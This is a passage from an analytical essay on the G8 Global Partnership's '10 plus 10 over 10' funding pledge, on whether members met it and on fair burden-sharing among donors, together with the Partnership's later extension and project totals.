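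Russia could spend more of its own money because it was one of the largest oil exporters and world prices roughly quadrupled between 2002 and 2008. The same wealth made it harder for other governments to justify their aid. Heyes and his colleague Wyn Bowen, whom Akbulut cites, thought that members played down their contributions partly because voters would not have understood why a country with so much energy income needed help. When the US government stopped asking Congress for money for Shchuchye in 2007, Russia could afford to take over much of the remaining construction.

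Russia spent eight times as much on destroying chemical weapons as on dismantling submarines, its other priority, and oil revenue does not explain the difference. Dismantling submarines cost less, at about $7 million each by Walker's figure, but it also had no treaty deadline. This suggests that the Chemical Weapons Convention strongly influenced where the new money went.

### What the $21 billion includes

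Most of the evidence that members reached $20 billion is one sentence in the U.S. State Department's *Global Partnership 2012* (2012), a web page from the year the United States chaired the group: the Partnership "has allocated about $21 billion worldwide". Akbulut cites this page for the claim that members had spent $21 billion, but allocated money is not always spent, so actual spending was probably lower. The State Department gives no breakdown by donor.

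The latest available figures for each donor provide a rough check.

| Source of the money | Date of figure | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in the former Soviet states | September 2009 | 7.8 |
| United States, elsewhere (committed) | September 2009 | 1.7 |
| Russia | 2010 | 5.6 |
| All other donors | 2007 to 2010 | 3.3 |
| **Total** | | **18.4** |

The $3.3 billion for the other donors uses May 2005 exchange rates. At the euro's early 2008 rate, it would be about $3.6 billion. The sum includes C$651 million that Canada had spent by May 2010, but the British and Japanese figures stop in 2007, so it understates the total for 2012.

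The United States was spending roughly $1.5 billion a year worldwide, which would have added about $3.5 billion by early 2012. That alone brings the total to almost $22 billion, so the State Department's figure of $21 billion is plausible. The figure very probably includes Russian money, because without Russia the same estimate comes to $16 billion, or perhaps $18 billion if the other donors spent faster. Akbulut also assumes that Russia's extra spending produced the surplus.

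The American figure seems to include some money committed before the summit. For eliminating strategic missiles and submarines in Russia, the annex shows $408 million committed since June 2002 but $704 million spent. Unless the accounts are wrong, the difference must come from earlier commitments, which the G8's counting rule allowed countries to include. Such gaps across all the American programmes total about $740 million, almost a tenth of what the United States had spent in the region.

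### Which versions of the pledge survive

The next table starts from $21 billion and subtracts the disputed parts. It puts Russia's contribution at $5.6 billion and assumes that the $21 billion includes all of it. It also subtracts $10 billion for American spending that continued earlier programmes, based on the pre-summit level of about $1 billion a year.

| What counts | Total | Reaches $20 billion? |
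|---|---|---|
| Everything | $21 billion | Yes |
| Russian money only up to the $2 billion pledge | $17.4 billion | No |
| No Russian money | $15.4 billion | No |
| Everything except continued American spending | $11 billion | No |
| Neither Russian money nor continued American spending | $5.4 billion | No |

Only the first total reaches the $20 billion target. The others are approximate, but no reasonable correction would bring them up to it. If the State Department left out some of Russia's spending, the total without Russia would be higher than $15.4 billion, though probably no more than the $18 billion estimated above. Using the weaker American baseline of $700 million a year would raise the last two totals to only $14 billion and $8.4 billion.

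The two halves of the "10 plus 10" formula had different results. The United States had spent $7.8 billion in the former Soviet states by September 2009, and at that pace it would have passed $10 billion before the end of 2011. It met its half of the commitment, although little of the money was new.

Whether the other countries kept their $10 billion pledge depends on whether Russia's own spending counts toward it, which nobody settled at the summit. Walker includes that spending, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *10 Plus 10 Over 10 Program* leaves it out. With Russia included, the other countries' total was about $9 billion by 2010 and almost certainly passed $10 billion by 2012. Without Russia, it was about a third of the target.

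### Whether a recipient's own money should count

The wording of the pledge supports counting Russia's money, because Russia was one of the eight governments that made it. The aim was to keep weapons away from terrorists, and destroying a nerve-gas shell serves that aim whoever pays for it. Donors had also pressed Russia to pay more, so it would be odd for them to leave its spending out of the total.

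Russia's spending also showed that it treated the work as its own responsibility. A government that pays for a plant has a stronger reason to get it running. According to the G8's 2008 report, Russia planned to complete Shchuchye, Maradykovsky and Leonidovka that year, and Kizner and Pochep in 2009. Leonidovka, which Russia funded mostly by itself, started work on schedule in September 2008, and Maradykovsky, also mostly Russian-funded, had been operating since 2006. The three plants with more foreign help were late. Shchuchye started in March 2009, Pochep started in November 2010, and Kizner was still not working in May 2011. But this is only weak evidence that this sense of responsibility made the difference, because Russia had also chosen to begin with the sites that held large munitions.

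One objection to counting Russia's own spending towards the $20 billion is that Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes each country pay for destroying its own chemical weapons, so most of Russia's $5.6 billion paid for work it was already obliged to fund. This objection is weaker for submarines, since no treaty required Russia to scrap its old attack submarines.

Counting Russia's domestic spending also gives Russia a privilege that the other members lacked. Akbulut points out that, with this one major exception, members reported only projects in other countries. The United States was destroying its own chemical weapons under the same convention, but it could not count that towards its $10 billion. If every member could have counted such work, the G8 might have reached $20 billion without anyone helping Russia.

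In the Partnership's early years, the Russian and US governments held that Russia's own spending should not count towards the $20 billion, and Bolton reported it separately in 2004. A 2012 total that includes this spending is based on a looser rule than the one the two governments defended while others were still deciding what to pledge.

The objections are stronger if the question is who shared the cost, because the second $10 billion was supposed to relieve the United States of part of the burden of helping Russia. If the other foreign donors had paid nothing and Russia had spent another $3.3 billion at home, the total would still have been $21 billion, but the United States would have been the only country giving aid. Russia's money belongs in an account of how the work was funded, but it isn't evidence that America's allies paid their share.

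### What members had achieved by 2011

The leaders at Kananaskis set a sum of money but no number of weapons to destroy. They could have reached $20 billion while accomplishing little, or finished the work for less. The G8's 2011 assessment reported that Russia had destroyed nearly half its chemical weapons, about 20,000 tonnes, and that 190 of 198 retired nuclear submarines had been defuelled and dismantled. It acknowledged Russia's "considerable effort" but added that destroying the rest of the chemical weapons would need more money.

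The 2010 annex gives the amount of chemical agent each plant had destroyed. The table combines these figures with the list of funders in the G8 (2011) progress report.

| Plant | Main sources of money | Tonnes destroyed by May 2010 | Share of all destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorny | Russia, with Germany, the EU and three others | 1,143 | 6% |
| Kambarka | Russia, with Germany, the EU and four others | 6,349 | 33% |
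| Maradykovsky | Mostly Russia | 4,873 | 26% |
| Leonidovka | Mostly Russia | 5,269 | 28% |
| Shchuchye | Russia, with the United States and 14 others | 1,325 | 7% |

The two plants that Russia funded mostly by itself account for more than half the total. Switzerland, the only foreign donor the G8 named at either plant, paid about €3.5 million, according to the annex. Foreign donors had more influence on the early progress, because they helped fund Gorny and Kambarka, the first two plants to open.

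The tonnes of agent destroyed are a poor measure of what each donor's money achieved. By 2007 Germany had given a little over $200 million to the plants at Gorny and Kambarka, which together destroyed almost 7,500 tonnes. The United States had spent $842 million on Shchuchye by September 2009, and by May 2010 the plant had destroyed less than a fifth as much. But Kambarka's agent was stored in bulk, whereas Shchuchye had to empty huge numbers of small shells filled with nerve agent.

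Those shells were also the weapons a terrorist could most easily steal and carry away. Walker counts more than 4 million nerve-agent artillery shells in the Russian stockpile, and the annex lists 2 million munitions like Shchuchye's at Kizner. By May 2010 Shchuchye had destroyed about a quarter of its agent, and Kizner had not started. If the two depots held similar numbers of shells, only about an eighth had been destroyed. Russia had destroyed close to half of its stockpile by weight, but a much smaller share of these shells.

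The figure of 190 submarines includes those that Russia had scrapped before the summit. Walker reports 148 dismantled by the end of 2006 and a pace of about 18 a year. If that pace had held since mid-2002, the yards would have dismantled nearly 70 before the Partnership began. By Russia's count, foreign partners had paid for 39 of the 148.

Results on plutonium were mixed. The United States had spent $990 million on replacing the power from Russia's last three plutonium-producing reactors, and two of them shut down ahead of schedule in 2008. It had spent only $65 million on disposing of Russia's existing 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium. For disposal, the G8's assessment listed only a newly signed protocol.

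Factors other than money also slowed chemical weapons destruction. By August 2010, Russia had destroyed about 48 percent of its stockpile and was putting off its 2012 deadline. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that month that American officials also expected to miss theirs. Russia finished in September 2017.

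## What a fair share would have been

The G8 asked members to pay "according to their respective means" but never turned that phrase into national shares. Each government could therefore pick the standard of fairness that suited it. At least four were available:

- ability to pay, under which richer countries pay more;
- benefit received, under which each country pays in proportion to what the work is worth to it;
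- responsibility for the danger, under which whoever made or owns the hazard pays to remove it;
- equal effort, under which every country makes the same sacrifice relative to its means, counting what it has already spent on the problem.

A country's fair share depends heavily on the standard used. If the G8 countries had divided the whole $20 billion in proportion to national income at market exchange rates, Russia would have owed about $290 million. If the owner of a danger had been required to pay for removing it, Russia would have owed nearly all of the $20 billion.

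### Pledges as a share of national income

Flournoy compared the pledges with ability to pay by dividing each donor's average annual pledge by its 2002 gross domestic product (GDP). The United States promised 0.0096 percent of its GDP a year, or about one dollar in every $10,400. Japan promised 0.0006 percent, the lowest share in the G8, although it was a leading donor of development aid.

A footnote cites the CIA's World Factbook for the GDP figures but omits how they were converted into dollars. The conversion could have used market exchange rates or purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices so that a haircut in Moscow counts the same as one in New York. Dividing each pledge by Flournoy's percentage gives the GDP figure used. *Size of the economy* (2004), a table in the World Bank's World Development Indicators, lists national income by both methods for comparison.

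| Country | Annual pledge as share of GDP (Flournoy) | GDP this implies, $ billion | Income at purchasing power parity, $ billion | Income at market exchange rates, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.0148% | 1,350 | 1,165 | 307 |
| United States | 0.0096% | 10,420 | 10,414 | 10,207 |
| Italy | 0.0090% | 1,440 | 1,510 | 1,101 |
| Canada | 0.0087% | 920 | 907 | 702 |
| Germany | 0.0069% | 2,170 | 2,226 | 1,876 |
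| France | 0.0063% | 1,540 | 1,609 | 1,362 |
| United Kingdom | 0.0049% | 1,530 | 1,574 | 1,511 |
| Japan | 0.0006% | 3,330 | 3,481 | 4,324 |

Flournoy's GDP figures are clearly adjusted for purchasing power, since the Russian one is more than four times Russia's income at market exchange rates. The World Factbook's *Russia* gives GDP only at purchasing power parity, as $1.409 trillion. This is slightly more than Flournoy's percentage implies, so she may have used a different update of the Factbook.

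Flournoy applied the adjustment to GDP but not to the pledges, which distorts the comparison. A country's share of income is the same in roubles as in dollars only if the pledge and the income are converted at the same rate. Roubles bought nearly four times as much inside Russia as the dollars they could be exchanged for bought in the United States, so dividing an unadjusted pledge by an adjusted GDP makes Russia's share look about a quarter of its true size. Prices in Japan were high, so its share looks too large. E-IR, a website on international relations, notes that the choice between adjusted and unadjusted GDP also changes comparisons of NATO allies' contributions.

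The dates don't match either. Flournoy converted the pledges at May 2005 exchange rates, but the GDP figures are for 2002, when the dollar was stronger. The next table uses income at market exchange rates throughout. Its last column also converts the pledges at October 2002 rates.

| Country | Flournoy's share | Market rates, pledges at 2005 values | Market rates, pledges at 2002 values |
|---|---|---|---|
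| Russia | 0.0148% | 0.0652% | 0.0652% |
| United States | 0.0096% | 0.0098% | 0.0098% |
| Canada | 0.0087% | 0.0114% | 0.0093% |
| Italy | 0.0090% | 0.0118% | 0.0091% |
| Germany | 0.0069% | 0.0080% | 0.0080% |
| France | 0.0063% | 0.0071% | 0.0055% |
| United Kingdom | 0.0049% | 0.0050% | 0.0050% |
| Japan | 0.0006% | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |

Russia ranks first in every version, but its lead varies widely. The share of its income that it pledged was about one and a half times the American share in Flournoy's table and almost seven times the American share at market exchange rates. The World Bank smooths exchange rates over three years. Using the 2002 rate alone would lower Russia's share to about 0.054 percent, still more than five times the American share.

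Russia's economy then grew so quickly that its extra spending was less of a burden than it looks. The $5.6 billion it had reported spending by 2010 was about 0.07 percent of its output over those years, close to the share it had originally pledged.

Canada, Italy and the United States are almost level when the dates match. Canada and Italy appear to overtake the United States in the middle column only because the dollar fell after 2002.

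### Dividing the second $10 billion

The even split between the United States and its allies was close to proportional to income. In 2002 the other six G7 countries had a combined income of $10.9 trillion at market exchange rates, against $10.2 trillion for the United States. Under a split based strictly on income, the US share would have been $9.7 billion instead of $10 billion.

The allies never divided their own half in this way. The table does it for them, again using 2002 exchange rates for the pledges.

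| Country | Share of the six countries' income | Proportional part of $10 billion | Pledge | Pledge as share of proportional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 40% | $3.98 billion | $0.20 billion | 5% |
| Germany | 17% | $1.73 billion | $1.50 billion | 87% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | $1.39 billion | $0.75 billion | 54% |
| France | 13% | $1.25 billion | $0.75 billion | 60% |
| Italy | 10% | $1.01 billion | $1.00 billion | 99% |
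| Canada | 6% | $0.65 billion | $0.65 billion | 101% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **$10 billion** | **$4.85 billion** | **49%** |

Canada and Italy pledged almost exactly their proportional shares. Britain and France pledged little more than half of theirs, but the table is slightly unfair to them because it leaves out the European Union's €1 billion pledge, which taxpayers in its member states funded. If the four European G8 members get credit for all of it, which is generous because other EU states also paid, they pledged $5 billion of their combined share of $5.4 billion.

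By this standard, Japan accounted for nearly all of the shortfall. Pledges, including the EU's, fell $4.15 billion short of the second $10 billion, and Japan's pledge was $3.8 billion below its proportional share. Adjusting incomes for purchasing power lowers Japan's share to about $3.1 billion, which is still fifteen times what it pledged.

Adding Russia to the group would have changed little for the others. Its share of the second $10 billion would have been about $270 million at market exchange rates, or $930 million at purchasing power parity, compared with the $2 billion it pledged.

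The G8 could also have interpreted ability to pay progressively, as most countries do with income tax, so that members with higher incomes per head 
paid a larger percentage of their income. Income per head in 2002 was $35,400 in the United States and $34,010 in Japan but only $2,130 in Russia, by the World Bank's market-rate figures. Under a progressive scale, Japan would have owed even more than under a proportional rule, and Russia would have owed next to nothing.

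### Benefit, responsibility and earlier effort

Dividing the cost by benefit would mean that no country paid more than the work was worth to it, but that benefit is hard to establish. No one can measure what it is worth to France that a shell in Siberia stays in its bunker, and a government asked to state its benefit would have good reason to understate it. We can only guess at how the countries would rank. Russia and the United States would probably come highest, because Russians lived beside the depots and would have been the first victims of a leak, while the United States had just suffered the September 2001 attacks and had the most reason to fear another.

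The benefits also reached countries outside the Partnership. China's economy was larger than Italy's, and it shared a border of more than 3,600 kilometres with Russia. Spain's economy was 85 percent the size of Canada's. Neither China nor Spain was among the donors with pledges in 2005, though Spain paid something through the EU budget. If countries should pay according to how much they benefit, the G8 should have charged both, but it had no way to do so.

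A split based on responsibility for the danger would have assigned the bill to Russia, which owned the weapons and had agreed by treaty to destroy the chemical ones. Paying the whole $20 billion over ten years would have cost it $2 billion a year, or 0.65 percent of its 2002 national income and nearly 3 percent of the $70 billion in budget revenues that The World Factbook reports for that year. This would have been a heavy but not impossible burden, and by 2008 Russia could have managed it fairly easily.

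This standard identifies who should pay, but the danger remains even if that country isn't ready to pay. Responsibility for the arsenal is also harder to assign than ownership, because the Soviet Union included fourteen republics besides Russia and built its weapons in a race with the United States. In practice the members compromised. Russia provided about a third of the recorded spending in the former Soviet states up to 2010, and other governments covered the rest.

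Equal effort gives the most surprising result, because what each country owed depends on when one starts counting. The G7 countries had given roughly $8 billion by 2002, and the $20 billion promised at Kananaskis brings the total to about $28 billion over two decades. The American share, based on income, would have been $13.6 billion. The United States had already paid $7 billion, so it would have owed $6.6 billion more and its allies $13.4 billion.

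An ally could reply that only money prompted by the new agreement should count as effort. At most $3.6 billion of the American pledge was new, or 0.0035 percent of American income a year. Nearly all of Canada's pledge was new, at 0.0093 percent of Canadian income a year, so by this measure Canada made more than twice the American effort.

Income is the most workable basis of the four. The figures are public, they do not depend on what governments say they value, and using them does not require settling disputes about Cold War history. But Japan's $200 million looks insufficient under any standard that assigns a substantial share to donors other than Russia, unless Japan gained far less from the work than countries half its size.

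### Why large countries tend to pay more than their share

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives the best-known economic explanation of unequal burdens. It explains through self-interest why the United States and other large NATO members devoted a larger share of their income to defence than small members did. Deterring an attack is a public good because an ally cannot easily be excluded from it and protecting one more ally costs the others little or nothing. Each government compares the full cost of an extra unit of defence with only its own part of the benefit. A government that pays nothing while others provide the good is free riding.

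Suppose their imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, can fund projects to secure dangerous material. Each project costs $10 million, and each extra one is worth less than the one before. Big is twice the size of Little, so every project is worth twice as much to it.

| Project | Worth to Big | Worth to Little | Worth to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $24 million | $12 million | $36 million |
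| Second | $18 million | $9 million | $27 million |
| Third | $12 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| Fourth | $8 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| Fifth | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |

On its own, Big would buy three projects at $10 million each, because the third is worth $12 million to it and the fourth only $8 million. Little would buy one. But once the two countries share the benefits, Little already gains from Big's three projects, and a fourth would be worth only $4 million to it, so it buys nothing. Big pays the whole $30 million and gets two thirds of the benefit, while Little gets the other third free.

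The outcome is also wasteful. A fourth project would be worth $12 million to the two countries together, more than it costs, but neither will buy it alone. If they agreed to split the cost of every project, with Big paying two thirds, the fourth would cost Big $6.7 million and Little $3.3 million. Each country would pay less than the project is worth to that country, so both would want it, though neither would want the fifth.

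Real cases are less extreme. Free protection leaves a small country somewhat richer, and it may spend part of the gain on more protection. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected small members to pay too little rather than nothing. They tested this on 14 NATO members and found that those with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence in 1964. The rank correlation was 0.49, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the United Nations, which sets quotas, larger countries came closer to meeting theirs. Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts to keep prices up.

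Threat reduction before 2002 fits the theory well. The United States had a little under half of the G7's income but paid at least seven eighths of the money, much as Big Atlantis would. The Kananaskis pledges reduced the imbalance on paper, with the United States pledging about 63 percent of the total promised by the G7 countries and the EU, at 2002 exchange rates. This is also consistent with the theory, since the September 2001 attacks presumably made the work more valuable to the allies.

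The pledges give a more mixed result. Among the 16 countries other than Russia that had named a sum by 2005, the rank correlation between income and pledge as a share of income is between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on the exchange rates used. That is slightly stronger than the NATO result. New Zealand, the Czech Republic and Poland are near the bottom of both rankings, and the United States is at or near the top. But within the G7 the correlation is negative, at −0.1 to −0.5. Canada had the smallest economy and pledged one of the highest shares, while Japan had the second-largest economy and pledged the lowest share.

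The result for all 16 countries may therefore depend less on a country's size than on whether it made the original promise. The G7 countries had publicly accepted a target of $20 billion. The small donors joined later, and nobody expected much from them.

"10 plus 10 over 10" resembled the cost-sharing that solves the problem in the example, but it lacked the essential feature, which is that each country pays a fixed percentage of every project. Under the Kananaskis arrangement, each government paid the full cost of the projects it chose, and the United States did not withhold money when Japan did, so the allies' incentives were the same as before.

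NATO had a better model in its shared pipelines and supply depots, for which members negotiated percentages. Figures in Olson and Zeckhauser imply that in 1960 the United States had 63 percent of the members' income and 74 percent of their military spending but paid only 37 percent of these shared costs. The negotiated percentages were only part of the reason, because the depots stood in continental Europe and eventually came to belong to the host countries, which therefore had something of their own to gain.

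### Donors with something of their own to gain

Economists such as Todd Sandler later developed a version of the theory that covers private gains of this kind. In this joint-product model, a contribution produces both a public good and a benefit that only the donor enjoys. A country will pay more when its private benefit is larger, even if the country is small and others are already providing the public good. Olson and Zeckhauser had already noticed this effect. For instance, when Portugal raised troops to fight in Angola, it also added to NATO's strength. They drew the odd conclusion that an alliance may benefit from some mutual suspicion, because members then keep larger forces for their own reasons.

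Norway is the best evidence for the joint-product model. As a small country it should have contributed little, but it pledged €100 million. At 2002 exchange rates that was 0.0057 percent of its income a year, a slightly larger share than France promised. Scrapping the Russian submarines near Norway's border protected everyone from stolen nuclear fuel and also protected Norwegian waters from leaks.

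The danger across its border with Russia set Norway apart. Two comparisons help to rule out wealth or the border alone as the explanation. Switzerland was also very rich, but it pledged about 0.0005 percent of its income. Finland's border with Russia was 1,313 kilometres long, compared with Norway's 196, but Finland pledged 0.0012 percent of its income.

Europe's spending on submarines and chemical weapons is harder to interpret. The joint-product model predicts that donors will favour work with local benefits and leave purely public goods, such as guarding plutonium, to whoever values them most. Roughly as predicted, the United States did most of the work on warheads and nuclear material, while the Europeans and Japan mostly paid for other things. Flournoy saw some sense in this division of labour but wanted the allies to do much more about material that terrorists could use.

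But donors did not always spend their money where they would benefit privately. Italy assigned €360 million to scrapping submarines in the Arctic, which did little for its own coast. Germany helped to build plants for destroying chemical weapons on the Volga and near the Urals, far from its own towns. Donors did gain a private benefit from contracts for their own firms, but firms can also earn money by installing fences and alarms at a nuclear store. Russia's preferences and its secrecy about nuclear sites explain the Europeans' choices at least as well as private benefits do.

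### The pledges that fit neither theory

Japan's pledge is the biggest problem for both theories. Japan had a large economy, so it should have paid a great deal, and it also had a private reason to pay because some of Russia's retired submarines lay across the Sea of Japan. Half of its pledge went to submarines, as the joint-product model would predict, but the total was too small to fit the model. Norway promised about twelve times as much relative to income.

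Defenders of the public-goods theory could answer that the "larger" member in the model is the one that values the good most, which may not be the richest. Japan may have valued Russian disarmament less. But without separate evidence of how much Japan valued it, this answer could explain any pledge. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, a critique written more than twenty years after the 1966 article, raises a related difficulty. It says the article implies that Japan was more or less a free rider, but calls the meaning of that claim "very much in doubt."

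Politics may be a more ordinary explanation. Japan and Russia had never signed a peace treaty after the Second World War and still disputed a group of islands, which made it awkward to ask the Japanese parliament for money for the Russian navy. Neither theory accounts for a donor's dislike of the recipient.

Canada, by contrast, pledged its full proportional share, even though it had the smallest economy in the G7, no retired Russian submarines near its towns and almost no earlier programme. As the summit's host, it had more reason than most to make its pledge look serious.

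Italy pledged almost exactly its proportional share but had paid only 3 percent of the pledge by June 2007. Both theories are about what countries contribute, so they don't directly address this gap between pledge and payment. Treating prestige as a private benefit in the joint-product model could explain it, because a government receives credit for a pledge at the summit, while the payments fall on later budgets and often on its successors. But this makes Japan's pledge of only $200 million more puzzling, since Japan could have had the same credit on the same terms.

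## The 2011 extension without a funding target

The United States tried to renew the "10 plus 10 over 10" formula five years before it expired. Before the G8 summit at Heiligendamm, Germany, in June 2007, American non-proliferation officials lobbied the other members for a second round, to begin in 2012. According to World Politics Review's *Future Global Nonproliferation Partnership Would Need More Follow-Through*, the United States would again have promised $10 billion over ten years, and the other seven G8 governments would have matched it. Those seven included Russia, so the proposal would have settled whether Russia's money counted towards the matching $10 billion, which had been left open in 2002.

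The leaders did not take up the proposal. They focused on climate change and other matters, and in their statement on non-proliferation they praised the Partnership but admitted that "more has to be done to increase the efficiency of our cooperation". It was a bad moment to ask for a second pledge, because by that month Italy had paid 3 percent of its first one and Japan 4 percent.

### From Muskoka to Deauville

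Canada made extending the Partnership one of the aims of its 2010 G8 presidency. President Obama supported the idea in April of that year at the first Nuclear Security Summit, where national leaders met in Washington to discuss keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. According to Jenkins, Obama called for ten more years with a broader mission and offered up to another $10 billion. Heyes and his colleagues, whom Akbulut cites, suspect that the American government held its summit shortly before the G8's partly to shift the Partnership's focus from Russia to nuclear material worldwide.

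When the G8 met at Muskoka, Canada, in June 2010, the leaders named four subjects for future work but could not agree to extend the partnership past 2012. Germany reportedly refused. Its government worried about the cost during a debt crisis and doubted that anyone could tell whether the new kinds of project spent their money well. The Arms Control Association's *Global Partnership Revamped in 2012* adds that the Germans expected these projects to be smaller, which would make them harder to judge. Their concern was reasonable, because members can measure the output of a plant for destroying nerve agent in tonnes but have no such measure for a course that trains customs officers.

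Germany gave way within a year. At Deauville, France, in May 2011, the G8 (2011) leaders agreed to extend the Partnership beyond 2012, admit more members and finish the priority projects in Russia. Their declaration gives no sum or end date, and its only sentence on money leaves members to decide on funding "on a national, joint, or multilateral basis".

The G8's assessment, published with the declaration, is slightly more specific. Each member would choose its own activities and decide its own funding, though members could coordinate case by case. Before taking on joint activities and new member countries, the G8 would have to agree on "appropriate funding and accounting mechanisms acceptable to all". New countries did join, but the Partnership's later accounts show little sign of a common accounting method.

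In January 2013 a Canadian official told the Arms Control Association that worries about extending the Partnership had "largely abated", because countries were still paying for new projects and getting measurable results. German officials did not respond to the association's request for comment.

### The $20 billion pledge that did not happen

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page on the Partnership gives a different account of Deauville, in which the G8 promised to raise another $20 billion over the next decade. The United States would provide $10 billion, Russia $2 billion, the other G8 states $7.5 billion, and the European Union and other countries $1.42 billion.

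In the 2011 Deauville texts, neither the declaration's paragraph on the Partnership nor the assessment's funding section mentions $20 billion or any national share. Akbulut and the Arms Control Association, both writing within two years of the summit, state that the members set no overall sum this time.

The page probably repeats the old pledges as if they were new. The American and Russian figures match those of 2002 and 2003, and the $1.42 billion is about what the European Union's original €1 billion was worth in May 2011. The page also says the money was mainly for the former Soviet states and Russia's retired submarines, although Russia had dismantled nearly all of those submarines by then. The $7.5 billion is harder to explain, because the other six governments' original pledges totaled only about $6.6 billion at 2011 exchange rates. Even so, the summit's own documents are better evidence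 than a later summary of them.

### The American and Canadian promises

Two governments did name sums for the second round. The United States announced $10 billion for 2012 to 2022, subject to approval by Congress each year. Canada promised $367 million for 2013 to 2018.

The American promise was weaker than the first, although it looks like a repeat. The first had at least matched American spending at the time. By 2010 the United States was allocating $1.45 billion a year across all regions, all of which counted under the new rules, so it could have cut spending by almost a third and still kept the promise. The promised money was also worth less, because American prices had risen by more than a quarter since 2002.

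Canada's promise comes to roughly $73 million a year if it covers five years. The US and Canadian dollars were almost equal in value at the time, so this is more than a quarter below the C$100 million a year that Canada's first pledge implied. But it is close to the C$79 million a year that Canada actually spent in 2007 and 2008, and may simply have been more realistic.

It is unclear whether either government delivered, because the Partnership's published totals begin in 2018 and combine all donors. Those totals add up to about $4.9 billion for 2018 to 2022. Even if the United States had provided all of it, it would have needed to spend another $5.1 billion between 2012 and 2017, or $850 million a year, to keep its promise. This is quite possible, since it allocated far more than that in 2010. If other members provided a third of the later money, the American figure for the early years rises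 to about $1.1 billion a year, which is still possible. The United States may well have kept its promise, but mostly through spending in the first half of the period.

### Membership without payment

Under the 2011 arrangement, each member decides on projects one at a time and reports them to that year's chair, who compiles a list. Members don't pledge an amount in advance, so there is no earlier figure to compare with what they report. Germany's foreign ministry announced that from 2012 it would fund projects according to "their specific requirements", without making national pledges beforehand.

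Jenkins, who chaired the Partnership in 2012, told the Arms Control Association that countries also did not have to commit money to join. Candidates had to accept the 2002 principles, and members looked for regional leaders and countries with useful expertise. A subgroup drew up a list of 18 candidates. According to the Global Partnership, members today commit their "talents, expertise, resources, networks, and influence", which a country can do without spending anything.

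Mexico joined in December 2012 as the first Latin American member. Its foreign ministry expected membership to improve Mexico's own cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Akbulut could not tell whether Mexico would pay for any work abroad. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Global Partnership Against the Spread of Materials and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013), Britain's report on its year as chair, describes the change as progress from a division between donors and recipients to a "genuine security partnership".

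There was a case for extending the partnership without a funding target. The original donors had joined to help Russia deal with the weapons and materials it inherited from the Soviet Union, but a smuggler can carry radioactive material through almost any port. A government that tightens its own border controls makes other countries safer, whether or not it sends money abroad. The Deauville assessment suggested inviting China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and Akbulut thought countries of that size were unlikely to accept second-class membership.

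In the Partnership's first decade, donor countries outside the G8 were typically invited to two of the four meetings a year and, in Jenkins's words, acted "more like observers than participants". From 2012 they could attend all four. A country could therefore join without paying anything and attend twice as many meetings as Norway had been offered ten years earlier in exchange for a promise of €100 million.

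The offer did not attract the countries the G8 most wanted. The Global Partnership's *GPWG Annual Project Report (2018)* lists 31 members, including the European Union but not China, India, Brazil or South Africa. There were still 31 members in early 2026.

### New subjects, new regions and the exclusion of Russia

The four subjects named at Muskoka and confirmed at Deauville replaced the priorities of 2002:

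- nuclear and radiological security;
- biological security;
- work with scientists who have dangerous expertise;
- help with carrying out UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups.

The list no longer included submarines, and members could return to the subject of chemical weapons if necessary. The last item on the list is so broad that, as Akbulut remarks, it is hard to think of any relevant activity it would exclude. A member could now count almost any work against these weapons, anywhere in the world.

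The projects also became much smaller. In 2012 members worked in Brazil, Libya and Nigeria, among other places, and one of their two "flagship" biological projects dealt with leftover stocks of rinderpest, a cattle disease eradicated the year before. In 2013 Britain held events to match project proposals with countries that might pay for them. Organisations submitted more than 100 proposals on nuclear and radiological security. By October members were actively discussing about 15 percent of them, and five were close to starting. Biological projects attracted well over $40 million in new money that year, a small fraction of what the United States had spent on the plant at Shchuchye alone. The British report called this creditable "in these resource strapped times".

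The 2018 list shows how varied the work had become. Japan was spending ¥2.3 billion (about $21 million at the time) on a medical research institute in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Denmark had given $2.3 million over several years to help Kenya write biosecurity laws and train university staff. Canada paid C$21,309 for research on nuclear disarmament that was to produce a 20-page report and briefings in five cities. Sweden listed its support for an insect research centre in Kenya whose stated mission is to reduce poverty and improve food supplies and health.

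By value, 27 percent of the 2018 projects were in Asia, 11 percent in Africa, 10 percent in Europe, 7 percent in the Middle East and 5 percent in the Americas. The remaining 40 percent covered several regions or the whole world.

Russia was still a member when this shift began, and in December 2013 the British minister Hugh Robertson wished it success as the next chair. Russia had been chair for less than three months when the leaders of the other seven countries, meeting at the Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague on 24 March 2014, expelled it from the G8 for annexing Crimea.

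When Russia was excluded, the Partnership lost its second-largest spender, although nearly all of Russia's money had gone to work inside Russia. The Partnership had been set up to destroy Russian weapons, and Russia had done more than any other member to keep it focused on work there. Decisions required consensus, so Russia had been able to block new recipients and new priorities until its exclusion. Ukraine has since become one of the main places where members work. A delegation led by Jenkins went there in June 2015 to discuss biological and nuclear security, and members now pay to protect Ukrainian nuclear sites from Russia.

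### What members have reported since 2018

The Global Partnership's *GP Annex*, a web page that collects the yearly project lists, gives the following totals. The last column shows the average value per project.

| Year | Members reporting | Projects | Reported value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | 295 | $1.1 billion | $3.7 million |
| 2019 | not given | 182 | $534 million | $2.9 million |
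| 2020 | 14 | 245 | $669 million | $2.7 million |
| 2021 | 10 | 181 | $477 million | $2.6 million |
| 2022 | 17 | 282 | $2.1 billion | $7.4 million |
| 2023 | 25 | 319 | $2.0 billion | $6.3 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 424 | $1.92 billion | $4.5 million |
| 2025 | 15 | 344 | $3.13 billion | $9.1 million |

The total fell by more than half between 2018 and 2021 and then rose more than sixfold by 2025. Actual spending on long-term projects rarely changes that sharply, so part of the swing must come from changes in who reported and how.

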